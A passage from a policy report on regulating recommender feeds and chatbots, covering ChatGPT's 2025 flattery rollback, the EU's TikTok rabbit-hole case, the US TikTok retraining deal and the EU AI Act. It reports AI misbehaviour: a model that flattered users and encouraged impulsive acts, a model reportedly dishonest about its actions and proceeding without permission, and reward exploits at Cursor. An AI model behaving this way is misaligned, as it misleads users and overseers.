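The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday, at a time when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The model praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. People complained immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was unacceptable.

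Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. This worked like a history update, so it could take effect quickly. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

The version OpenAI restored had problems too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too flattering. Restoring an earlier version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in service for about five days, so it is unlikely to account for many of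 these cases, and the cases alone can't establish how much flattery contributed. But they do suggest that the versions in service for longer deserved at least as much scrutiny as HH.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to announce small updates. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, flattering replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025. In September 2026 the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is good evidence that behavioural problems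 can now stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the company can catch faults that no test yet covers, which was the difficulty in 2025.

### What a release date was worth

Because the change came in a distinct release, OpenAI knew when it had happened and could restore the previous version. Users could compare Friday's chatbot with Thursday's. The company could also review its decision to release, including who had raised doubts and why it had overruled them, and it changed its rules as a result. None of this prevented the failure, because the people who could have stopped the release trusted a measure that improves when the chatbot flatters users.

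At Cursor, a corrected reward could start to affect users with the next version, about five hours later, though the model might need several rounds of training to unlearn the faulty behavior. This is an advantage over OpenAI, which needed a day just to restore an old version. But the speed helps only after somebody notices a fault, and in the one case where Cursor explains how an exploit was discovered, its engineers found it by monitoring the model's behavior.

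Updating ChatGPT every five hours would probably not have helped. If OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train and to judge each version, the chatbot would have grown more flattering in small steps, with no sudden change for users to protest. The March version supports this a little, since it was already too flattering and OpenAI had left it in place. Small steps do let engineers change one part of the reward at a time and see the effect, whereas OpenAI had combined several changes and had to separate their effects afterwards.

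### How code and chat differ from a video feed

A video feed that learns to exploit its reward can only show videos that people have uploaded, although creators may start making what the feed rewards. Composer and ChatGPT write their own output, so training can lead them to responses that nobody anticipated, such as a deliberately broken command.

Programmers can test code by running it, so those who accept a bad suggestion will often find out the same day. Someone whose business plan ChatGPT has praised may not find out for a year whether the plan works, and someone who has watched three hours of videos may never decide whether it was worth it. Programmers also mostly want to finish, so they don't want to spend extra time in the editor, while video platforms often count extra time as success. ChatGPT falls between the two, because people come to it for answers but OpenAI also tracks how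 often they come back.

Cursor and OpenAI described training one model for everybody, without per-user embeddings. A fault therefore reaches all users at once, which makes it easier to notice than a fault in the feed of one person in 10,000. The effect can still vary with a user's history. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

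The training data is also more sensitive than a list of skips and likes, because records of coding sessions can contain a company's source code and passwords. In November 2026, Cursor disclosed in *An update on our recent security incident* that an attacker had copied such records, mostly from 2025, from storage that Cursor shared with an outside supplier. Cursor had permission to train on these records, which came from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on its privacy mode. A few contained working credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of the company's other systems.

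## The European Commission's case against TikTok's For You feed

Faults in a video feed are harder for users to spot than the flattery they complained about in OpenAI's model. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The case is about the For You feed's "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

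Officials said the case was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, 2026). TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they distort its platform's architecture (Chan, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, 2026). The Commission had not made a final decision as of early December 2026, so its findings are still accusations.

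### Two duties and a possible fine

The DSA places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" their service creates, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender contributes. They must do so at least once a year, and before they launch any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

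Martin reports that TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the problems, but the Commission accuses the company of failing to analyse them properly or set appropriate safeguards.

TikTok can now read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators will give its view. If the Commission then confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). Neither TikTok nor ByteDance publishes its revenue, so outsiders can't work out the maximum fine in euros.

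This is the third set of findings against TikTok this year. The first, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), also covered the recommender, along with endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. The second concerned the protection of minors.

### Evidence without the algorithm

The investigators chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One official described them as the "least harmful" category. The alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds or thousands of them in a row. This choice keeps the case focused on the feed's design, because TikTok can't resolve it by promising to remove more videos. It also makes the harm harder to prove, because the Commission has to show that a sequence of videos harms people when each one looks harmless.

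Martin reports that the investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. Psychiatrists, psychologists and specialists in system design helped them study about 20,000 videos. The investigators also ran tests and keep the methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

That is plausible, because the accusation concerns what the feed does. Suppose investigators create 200 accounts that behave identically, except that half watch every dieting video to the end and half skip them. If the first group's feeds fill up with dieting videos and the second group's don't, the difference in watching caused the difference in feeds, whatever the code looks like. The test couldn't show whether the system had used the accounts' histories as input or trained on their behaviour. It also couldn't show that anyone's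 health suffered, which is presumably why the Commission brought in psychiatrists.

Nobody outside the case can yet judge how strong the evidence is. At 400 videos a day, as on the platform in the bedtime experiment, 20,000 videos would fill only 50 daily feeds. That could be enough if the investigators sampled the videos well, but the public accounts don't include the selection method. TikTok has the right to check and challenge the evidence.

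### A rabbit hole with frozen parameters

A recommender can lead someone down a rabbit hole without changing a single parameter. Suppose 10% of the videos in a user's feed are about dieting, and the user watches each of those for 30 seconds and every other video for 10. A fixed rule gives dieting the same share of the next batch of videos as it had of the viewing time in the last batch. If the current share is s, the next is

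3s / (3s + (1 − s)).

The odds of a dieting video, s / (1 − s), triple with every batch. The table also shows two versions of what happens if the user presses "not interested" during the second batch. In one, the press halves the odds once. In the other, it divides the odds by three in every later batch.

| Batch | Dieting videos, no press | One-off effect | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
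| 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 60% | 25% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% | 25% |

The one-off press delays the rabbit hole by less than one batch. TikTok's real feed is far more complicated, but the Commission describes something similar. According to Martin, the Commission says that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission also thinks the feed prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

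Everything in the table is a history update. If the Commission ordered TikTok to freeze its model's parameters, the share of dieting videos could still rise from 10% to 90%, because the model would still take what the user has just watched as input.

Freezing the model would make it slower to pick up a new dieting trend, because it would have no embeddings for new videos. Online learning could also narrow a user's feed faster if the model learned from other users that people who linger on such videos keep watching them. TikTok's *Control your scroll*, a handout on how the feed works, lists both how long a user watched a video and what people with shared interests enjoyed. The model can get the first from one user's history but needs data from many users for the second. Either signal could lead to the same feed, so the case doesn't depend on whether the For You feed trains online, which the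 published accounts of ByteDance's systems don't establish.

### What dispersion is supposed to do

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion". Its models are designed to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that the rules allow but that may become a problem when someone sees them repeatedly. The company calls such videos "Concentrated Content". In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) finds that TikTok's 2025 risk report to the Commission never specifies how much repetition the company tolerates.

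The effect of a dispersion rule depends heavily on its limit. For someone who watches 300 videos a day, a rule against two dieting videos in a row would still allow 150 of them, while a limit of one in ten would allow 30. An operator could call both rules dispersion. Any such rule also depends on a system that recognises the theme, and a "what I eat in a day" video could easily be classified as cooking.

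Isola's main criticism is that the report measures the wrong things. TikTok grouped repeated exposure with risks such as extended use and dangerous challenges under the broad category "Online Engagement Risks", and rated the whole category "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. To support the lower rating, the report counts videos that TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether it works.

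Isola writes that the report also measures user controls by how many people adopt them, not by what they achieve. A button that a million people press would score well on this measure even if it changed their feeds for only ten minutes and left the rabbit holes in place.

Isola argues that the right measure is how often, and for how long, people get successive recommendations that are harmful because of their repetition. TikTok could approximate this from its logs. For each user, it could find the largest number of dieting videos in any run of 100, then report how many users exceeded 30, with and without dispersion. TikTok may already have such figures, but the Commission saw internal documents and still concluded that the analysis was inadequate, which makes it less likely that the published report merely left out a good study.

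### The users who went without

According to a Bloomberg investigation from August 2026 that Martin summarises, an internal TikTok review described a control group of about 10% of users, from whom the company withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. Martin's summary doesn't establish that the changes would have prevented his death. US senators demanded answers from TikTok in August.

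A control group is the best way to find out whether a safeguard works, and the lack of long-term holdouts is a weakness of several systems in earlier sections. But the operator has to decide how many people to leave unprotected. If a safeguard halved the share of users who see a long run of sad videos, from 2% to 1%, then with 10,000 people in each group the operator would expect about 200 cases without the safeguard and 100 with it, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Ten percent of users on a platform the size of TikTok is many millions of people, far more than that test needs.

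Suppose the operator wants to know whether the safeguard halves the rate of a rare medical emergency, from 2 in 100,000 users to 1 in 100,000. It needs 10 million people in each group to expect the same 200 and 100 cases. A very large control group can therefore be statistically justified for the rarest and most serious harms, but it is also hardest to defend leaving people unprotected from those harms. Medical researchers handle this conflict by asking participants for consent and stopping a trial early once the benefit is clear. Martin's account mentions neither practice. A platform could also test on the common outcome, long runs of sad videos, and give everyone the safeguard as soon as those become less frequent.

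### Viewing time against stated preferences

At this stage, the Commission thinks TikTok needs to rely more on users' explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find and use, test the algorithm regularly, and disable viewing time as a recommendation signal rather than just give it less weight.

A recommender can read viewing time in a user's history, train on it as a label, and add a prediction of it to the ranking formula. If TikTok removed viewing time only from the formula and ranked videos by predicted likes, the history could still show that a user watches every dieting video to the end. The model might then predict more likes for dieting videos and recommend them anyway. Likes alone can also create the feedback loop. The table in the example above would be the same if the rule counted likes instead of seconds and the user liked dieting videos three times as often as other videos.

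The best-known evidence that what people engage with differs from what they say they want comes from a February 2023 survey of about 800 American Twitter users by Smitha Milli and colleagues. They showed each user posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the latest posts from accounts the user followed, and asked whether the user wanted to see such posts. Anger appeared in 62% of the algorithm's political posts, compared with 52% of the chronological ones. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer its political posts.

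The researchers then ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the amount of angry and hostile content, which supports the Commission's remedy. It also tended to favour posts from the user's own political side, so it might strengthen echo chambers. The researchers did not test the new ranking over weeks of use, and results for posts about politics may not apply well to videos about dieting.

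Explicit preferences are also scarce. Suppose a new video reaches 1,000 people, and 1% of them press a button or answer a question about it. The platform gets 1,000 viewing times but only ten opinions. If 20% of all viewers would say they want more such videos, an estimate from 1,000 answers would typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points, and one from ten answers by about 13. To get 1,000 answers, the platform would have to show each new video to a hundred times as many people. The ten who answer may also differ from the 990 who don't.

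One solution is to train a model to predict what people would say if asked. In its comments on the Commission's guidelines for protecting minors, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, asked for related guidance on how platforms can best use predictions based on explicit preferences. But the most useful input for such predictions is probably behaviour, including viewing time. Platforms could still use this method if the Commission banned viewing time only as a measure of success, but the predictions would get worse if it also banned viewing time as an input.

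People's stated preferences can also mislead. Thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users helped make the model's answers more flattering. A person with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more dieting videos, and a feed that followed the request would lead them into the same rabbit hole. KGI proposes optimising for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that fit people's considered, forward-looking preferences. That describes the aim better than clicks or button presses do, but the feed may have shaped those considered preferences too.

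The case for relying less on viewing time is therefore strongest when a user has asked to see less of something but keeps watching it. The Commission says that TikTok's feed then gives more weight to viewing time than to the request. In most other cases the user has made no request, so the platform would need some evidence from behaviour to choose among millions of videos.

### The recommender clause in the KIDS Act

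The Commission wants to write a version of this remedy into law for children, and published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September 2026. Most attention has gone to Article 6, which would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on social networks and video platforms. But Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the draft's more than 40 articles deal almost entirely with the design of services and hardly with content.

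Martin reports that officials told journalists the TikTok investigation directly inspired a provision of the EU KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, describes a stricter rule that requires recommenders to drop implicit engagement signals for minors.

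The two versions would have very different effects. Suppose a feed predicts that a teenager has a 90% chance of watching a dieting video to the end and a 10% chance of saying they want more like it. For a pottery video, the figures are 50% and 90%. With 95% of the weight on watching and 5% on the stated preference, the dieting video scores 0.86 and the pottery video 0.52, so the dieting video ranks first even though the feed doesn't rely solely on engagement. If the feed had to drop the prediction of watching altogether, the pottery video would rank first, with 0.90 to the dieting video's 0.10. A rule against relying "solely" on engagement would make little difference without a minimum weight for the other signals or a test of the result.

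The Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors already recommend that users' feedback should have a "lasting impact" on their feed, as in the right-hand column of the table above. According to KGI, the guidelines were the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals from explicit user input. But they aren't binding. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the new law would turn some of them into binding duties, which regulators would enforce on social media through the DSA's existing system.

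Galissaire also notes that these duties would apply unless a provider has established that a user is over 18. An adult who hasn't proved their age could therefore get the children's version of the feed. Article 9 would also prohibit designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the proposed Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

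Under the strictest rule, Dreyer explains, video platforms made for under-13s could admit them through a parent's account, but only with recommendations and search switched off. That would prevent rabbit holes like those in the TikTok case, whether they come from a user's history or from the model's training. The rules are still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change them.

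### A yearly assessment of a feed that changes in minutes

The DSA requires yearly risk assessments, a schedule that suits a product that changes in distinct releases. If a recommender receives new parameters every five minutes, it goes through about 105,000 versions between assessments. The duty to assess critical new functions before launch probably wouldn't help, because a routine update adds no function, even though thousands of updates together could change what people see more than a new button would.

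Testing outcomes repeatedly, as the Commission's demand for regular testing suggests, makes more sense than having an expert spend a month reviewing one version of the model, because the feed the expert described would no longer exist. Every week, a platform could run 400 test accounts that watch dieting videos to the end for the first hour and then press "not interested". It would record how many of the next 200 videos were about dieting and how long the button's effect lasted. A rise from 20 accounts with mostly dieting videos one week to 60 the next would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

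Such a test would detect a rabbit hole whether it came from a history update, an online update or a new release, but it wouldn't identify the cause. Test accounts also behave more simply than people do, so the platform would have to check the results against real users' logs.

The Commission's secrecy makes this harder for TikTok. A company can't run an unpublished test before it releases a change, so it learns that it has failed only when it is accused. If regulators published their test accounts, a platform could treat those accounts differently from everyone else's. The Commission could instead publish what it measures and the level of repetition it considers too high, and keep only the accounts and their viewing patterns secret.

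## Retraining and inspecting TikTok's algorithm in the United States

US lawmakers have worried more about who controls TikTok's feed than about how it affects users. A 2024 law banned the app unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of the American service. Congress feared that China's government could collect Americans' data or quietly change what they saw. In January 2026 a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the service and promised to retrain the recommendation algorithm on US data and to check the source code with help from Oracle, an American cloud company.

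"The algorithm" can mean the source code, the trained parameters or both. One company can own the code while another trains the parameters, so a promise to retrain the algorithm doesn't show who controls the code.

### What the documents establish

The 2024 law rules out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" between ByteDance and the new operator. President Trump's September 2025 executive order, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, determined that the deal met this requirement because the venture would control the operation of the algorithms and code.

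Silver Lake's announcement of the venture's founding, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, commits the venture to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US user data and to keep it in Oracle's cloud. The venture also commits to reviewing source code continually with Oracle's help. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. TikTok's global business, which ByteDance owns, still manages advertising and e-commerce.

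Neither document mentions a licence or names the algorithm's owner. According to a Congressional Research Service report summarised by Legis1, a legislative news service, ByteDance owns the intellectual property and licenses a copy to the venture. Fortune (2025) described the same arrangement when the deal was still a proposal. In May, Markey (2026), a US senator, asked the venture for a copy of the licence. He wanted to know whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or would continue to oversee it.

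The order requires "trusted security partners" to retrain and monitor every recommendation model that uses US data, but the announcement says the venture will do the retraining itself. The venture also promises to retrain only the "content recommendation algorithm", which may not include the models that choose adverts. Oracle is not a fully independent inspector, since it owns part of the company whose code it checks.

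### From "retraining" to "has revised"

The main public evidence that retraining has begun is a letter dated 6 March 2026, in which the venture's general counsel told the White House that the venture was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. In July, Justice Department lawyers relied on this letter to conclude that federal employees could use TikTok on government devices. Their opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), states in its summary that the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but it cites no newer evidence that the work was finished. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) then withdrew the guidance that had kept the app off government devices.

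The lawyers also reason that ByteDance can't be called the developer of the current code, because the venture is revising the code's most critical component. Retraining alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it changes the parameters and can leave every line of code as ByteDance wrote it. The conclusion would be stronger if "updating" meant rewriting the code, but the lawyers don't establish that it does.

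Two investors in TikTok's competitors and a former ByteDance employee, who all say that the deal cost them money, are challenging it in court. Tan, Reid and Doe (2026), in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, allege that the venture has too few engineers to run the app, shares machine-learning models with ByteDance and often sends it the results of searches on American data. The venture told the White House that ByteDance's staff may not "directly" access or retrieve data from the secured system. Both accounts could be true, because an analyst in the United States can send a table of results to Beijing without giving anyone there direct access.

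### Two ways to retrain

According to an internal memo that Fortune (2025) reported on in December, retraining was meant to keep the feed free from outside manipulation. Whether it can do so depends on where training starts and what data it uses.

It isn't publicly known whether the feed already used online learning. If it did, it was retraining on American behaviour before the deal, along with behaviour from other countries, and the venture could keep its promise just by removing the foreign data.

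Engineers can continue training from the existing parameters, which takes less computation than starting over and avoids a sudden drop in quality. Suppose someone had tampered with the old model so that it estimates that 5% of viewers will finish a video about a certain protest, when the true rate is 40%. Each new view moves the estimate 1% of the way towards what the viewer did. The estimate averages about 8% after ten views and 39.8% after 500, by which point the effect of the tampering has almost disappeared. But a low estimate also keeps the video from getting views, so the old model's influence lasts longest on the subjects it suppressed. An embedding that gets no new training examples may keep its old value indefinitely.

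The alternative is to start from random parameters. This is practical for at least some large models, since Pinterest retrains its ranking model from scratch twice a week. Starting over removes everything stored in the old parameters, but the training data still reflects the old model's choices of which videos to show.

Suppose 10% of Americans would finish protest videos 60% of the time and everyone else would finish them 10% of the time, but the old model showed these videos only to the second group. Its log would show a finishing rate of 10% and contain no data on how the first group responds to them. A new model trained on that log would probably rank the videos low for everybody, and so would not collect the data needed to correct the error. The suppression would pass from the old model to the new one even though they share no parameters. Reweighting the log can't fix this, because the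 first group had no chance of seeing the videos. The venture would have to show them to some people in that group and record the results.

It could also discard the old logs, but it would still need a way to choose videos while it collected new data, and showing random videos for weeks would drive users away. To save time, it might instead train the new model to imitate the old one's scores, much as Yandex's Sona learns from a teacher model. Most of the old behaviour would then survive, even if the new model started from randomly initialised weights. Even if the new model used neither the old logs nor the old scores, users would still follow accounts that the old feed had introduced them to.

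Another drawback of training only on American data is that a video already popular in Brazil would arrive with no record of how anyone had reacted to it. The venture could wait for American reactions or import the embedding that ByteDance had trained abroad. Importing it would help the venture deliver the "global TikTok experience" it promises, but would again give ByteDance a way to influence the American ranking.

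Retraining also doesn't change the ranking formula. If the formula gives too much weight to viewing time, retraining will improve the predictions of viewing time but leave that weight the same.

### What a reader of the code can find

Oracle began inspecting TikTok's recommendation system before the venture existed. TikTok (2025) said that Oracle had analysed the system during two years of uninterrupted access. According to Fortune (2026), the deal looks much like a plan ByteDance proposed years ago.

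In 2024 the Justice Department told a court that such inspections would not be enough. Markey cites a declaration in which a department official said that TikTok had two billion lines of code and that reviewing them would take three years, based on an estimate from Oracle. At that rate, reviewers would cover 1.8 million lines a day. If engineers changed 0.1% of the code daily, they would alter two million lines, and the reviewers would never catch up. Reviewers could save time by starting with the parts that rank videos and using software to search the rest. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that criticises the deal, reports that earlier security audits stalled because of the amount of code.

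From the code they read, reviewers can see what training rewards, which data goes into the model and where data leaves the system. They can also find hand-written rules. A rule that halves the score of any video mentioning a protest, for example, would be strong evidence of deliberate suppression.

If training has put the same suppression into the parameters, it can be invisible in the code. In the one-number model from the start of this report, Ana's number is 1. If a protest video's number is 0, the model gives her a 50% chance of watching it, and if the number is −2, the chance is 12%. The code multiplies the two numbers in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only the code can't tell which video Ana will see.

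A reviewer with access to the parameters could give the model the same user history with two videos that differ only in subject, and compare the predictions. A large gap would deserve investigation, though it could also mean that Americans tend to skip protest videos. The official whom Markey cites similarly said that reviewing code could not establish whether TikTok would use a feature for commercial or malicious ends. If the model learns online, the venture would have to keep repeating the test.

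Markey raises another difficulty with a hypothetical case in which ByteDance sends an urgent security fix that also contains a hidden change to the ranking. The venture would have to either release the fix at once or leave users exposed while reviewing it. The venture's own engineers could write such fixes instead, but TikTok argued in a 2024 court filing, quoted by Tan and colleagues, that a new team would need years to learn the code. TikTok was fighting the law at the time, so it had reason to stress the difficulty.

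### Rebuilding one recommendation

Soon after the handover, users accused TikTok of suppressing posts critical of President Trump, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced an inquiry, according to EMARKETER's *Trust in TikTok's growth and algorithm sways after US transition*. Some users also couldn't search for certain topics or found their feeds filled with videos in Russian. The venture blamed technical faults on an outage at an Oracle data centre.

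An outage, a new filter or a retrained model could make a post disappear from people's feeds. To find out which was responsible, an investigator would have to reconstruct what the system did for particular users on particular days, which requires four kinds of record.

| Record | What it has to include | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The embeddings and network weights on the servers at that moment | A later model may rank the same posts differently |
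| Inputs | The user's history as the model read it, and every candidate post | The investigator can't tell a post with a low score from one the system never considered |
| Code version | The program, its ranking weights, filters and moderation lists | A filter may have removed the post before the model scored it |
| Random choices | Exploration draws and the user's A/B test group | The investigator may mistake a chance result for the model's preference |

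Even with all four, two nearly equal scores may swap places when the calculation runs again, because rounding depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. Saving the original scores solves this.

The parameters take up the most space. If a five-terabyte model changes every minute, saving every version in full takes 7.2 million gigabytes a day. Saving one full copy at midnight and then only the changes takes far less space, and an investigator can rebuild the model for any minute by applying the changes in order. At 400 megabytes of changed embeddings a minute, the Monolith paper's illustrative figure, the changes add 576 gigabytes a day to the full copy. If a tenth of the model changes every ten minutes, they add 72,000 gigabytes a day.

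An operator could instead save all the data used to produce a random sample of recommendations. If ranking 1,000 videos uses 1,000 embeddings of 4 kilobytes, the embeddings for each ranking take up about 4 megabytes, and saving 100,000 rankings a day would require about 400 gigabytes of storage daily. Such a sample could show whether posts critical of Trump ranked lower in late January than a week earlier, but it probably couldn't explain why a particular person's post disappeared.

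The safeguards the venture described to the White House don't include such an archive. Its outside experts audit and certify its privacy and cybersecurity programme, which is a different task from checking what the feed recommends.

### What X let outsiders read

In March 2023, X, then called Twitter, published much of the code its recommender used to gather and rank posts, but withheld the trained parameters and the training data. It soon also published the weights in its ranking formula, which counted a reply 27 times as much as a like.

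Readers found labels in the code that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, who owned the company. Twitter's engineers removed the labels and said they had used them only to compile statistics. Reviewing the code let outsiders find the labels within hours, but they couldn't fully check the engineers' explanation without the rest of the system.

X's 2026 releases went further by including the parameters of a small, frozen model as well as code and ranking weights. X still hasn't published the training data or the live model's parameters, so outsiders can see how the system combines its predictions but can't reconstruct what X showed anyone on a given day. Oracle should have much deeper access to TikTok, but the public can't verify its findings.

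### Orders to delete a model

Retraining and inspection are options only if the operator may keep its model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes ordered companies to delete models built on data they obtained unlawfully.

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. According to the FTC, Everalbum had misled people about its use of facial recognition and had kept photos after promising to delete them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app for children had collected without proper parental consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops. These requirements are meant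 to stop companies from continuing to benefit from data they have had to delete.

Such an order is easiest to carry out when engineers can match a stored set of data to the models they trained on it, but online learning mixes lawful and unlawful data in one continuous stream. A video platform might discover in December, for example, that it trained on the behaviour of 50,000 children from March to June without their parents' consent.

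Deleting the children's own embeddings would not remove their influence on the rest of the model, and restoring a copy from February would also erase nine months of learning from lawful data. Engineers could retrain the model from random parameters on the stored examples, excluding the children's, but some of the remaining examples would still record how other people reacted to recommendations that the children's data had influenced.

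Waiting for the influence to fade doesn't give a clear end point either. In a model that moves 1% of the way towards each new label, an old label keeps about 0.004% of its original influence after 1,000 newer labels. But if nobody has watched a video since June, its embedding may still hold everything the model learned about it from the children. The order against Everalbum covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. Read literally, that would cover every version of the video platform's model since March, however small the remaining effect.

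An order covering a continuously trained model would therefore have to specify more than deletion. It could require training to start from random parameters, list the data the company may use, and set a date by which the company must remove the old parameters from its servers. To comply, the company would need to know which person each training example came from and whether it had permission to use the example. Records that detailed are themselves sensitive personal data, and the longer a platform keeps them so that it can later remove someone's influence from the model, the more data it holds that could leak.

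## The EU AI Act's rule for systems that learn after release

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and was amended in July 2026, requires providers of certain systems to decide before release how far those systems may change. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before release, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Some later changes require a new assessment. Reassessing a model after every update would be impractical if it changes every minute, so the Act exempts changes that the provider planned in advance.

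The Act doesn't treat video feeds as high-risk, so they don't need the exception. But it probably does treat some systems that target job adverts as high-risk, and these can learn from clicks just as a video feed does.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Because the definition says "may", a model with frozen parameters can also be an AI system.

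Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

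CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, applies the Act's definition of "substantial modification" to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. It is harder to classify routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications, which might slightly shift the software's accuracy between demographic groups.

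Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, it exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes. CERRE concludes that online learning may therefore fall outside the modification rules, as long as it stays within the limits set in the risk assessment.

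Providers still have other duties when changes are planned. Article 15(4) requires them to design systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will distort future inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. According to Recital 155, this monitoring helps them deal promptly with risks from continued learning.

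Article 15(4) covers feedback loops only in systems that "continue to learn", and it is unclear whether a history update counts as learning. A frozen model that reads people's latest clicks can also create a feedback loop. If reading new history doesn't count as learning, the Article 15(4) duty doesn't apply to that model, although the general requirements on data and accuracy still do.

### December 2027, and not for everyone

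None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), one reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only the standard on quality management had appeared by then.

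Systems already in service may have longer to comply. Under the 2024 text, the rules apply to most of them only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A company could release an online learner in November 2027, before that date, and argue that new parameters never change its design. A regulator could reply that the exception for planned changes can't apply, because it covers only changes planned in an assessment and the system never had one.

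The European Commission planned to publish guidance on many such questions during 2026, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification and a voluntary template for monitoring. In June, CERRE still described the modification guidelines as forthcoming, and they appear to be unpublished as of early December.

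### How social media feeds stayed out

Annex III lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Recommending videos or posts isn't among them. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote.

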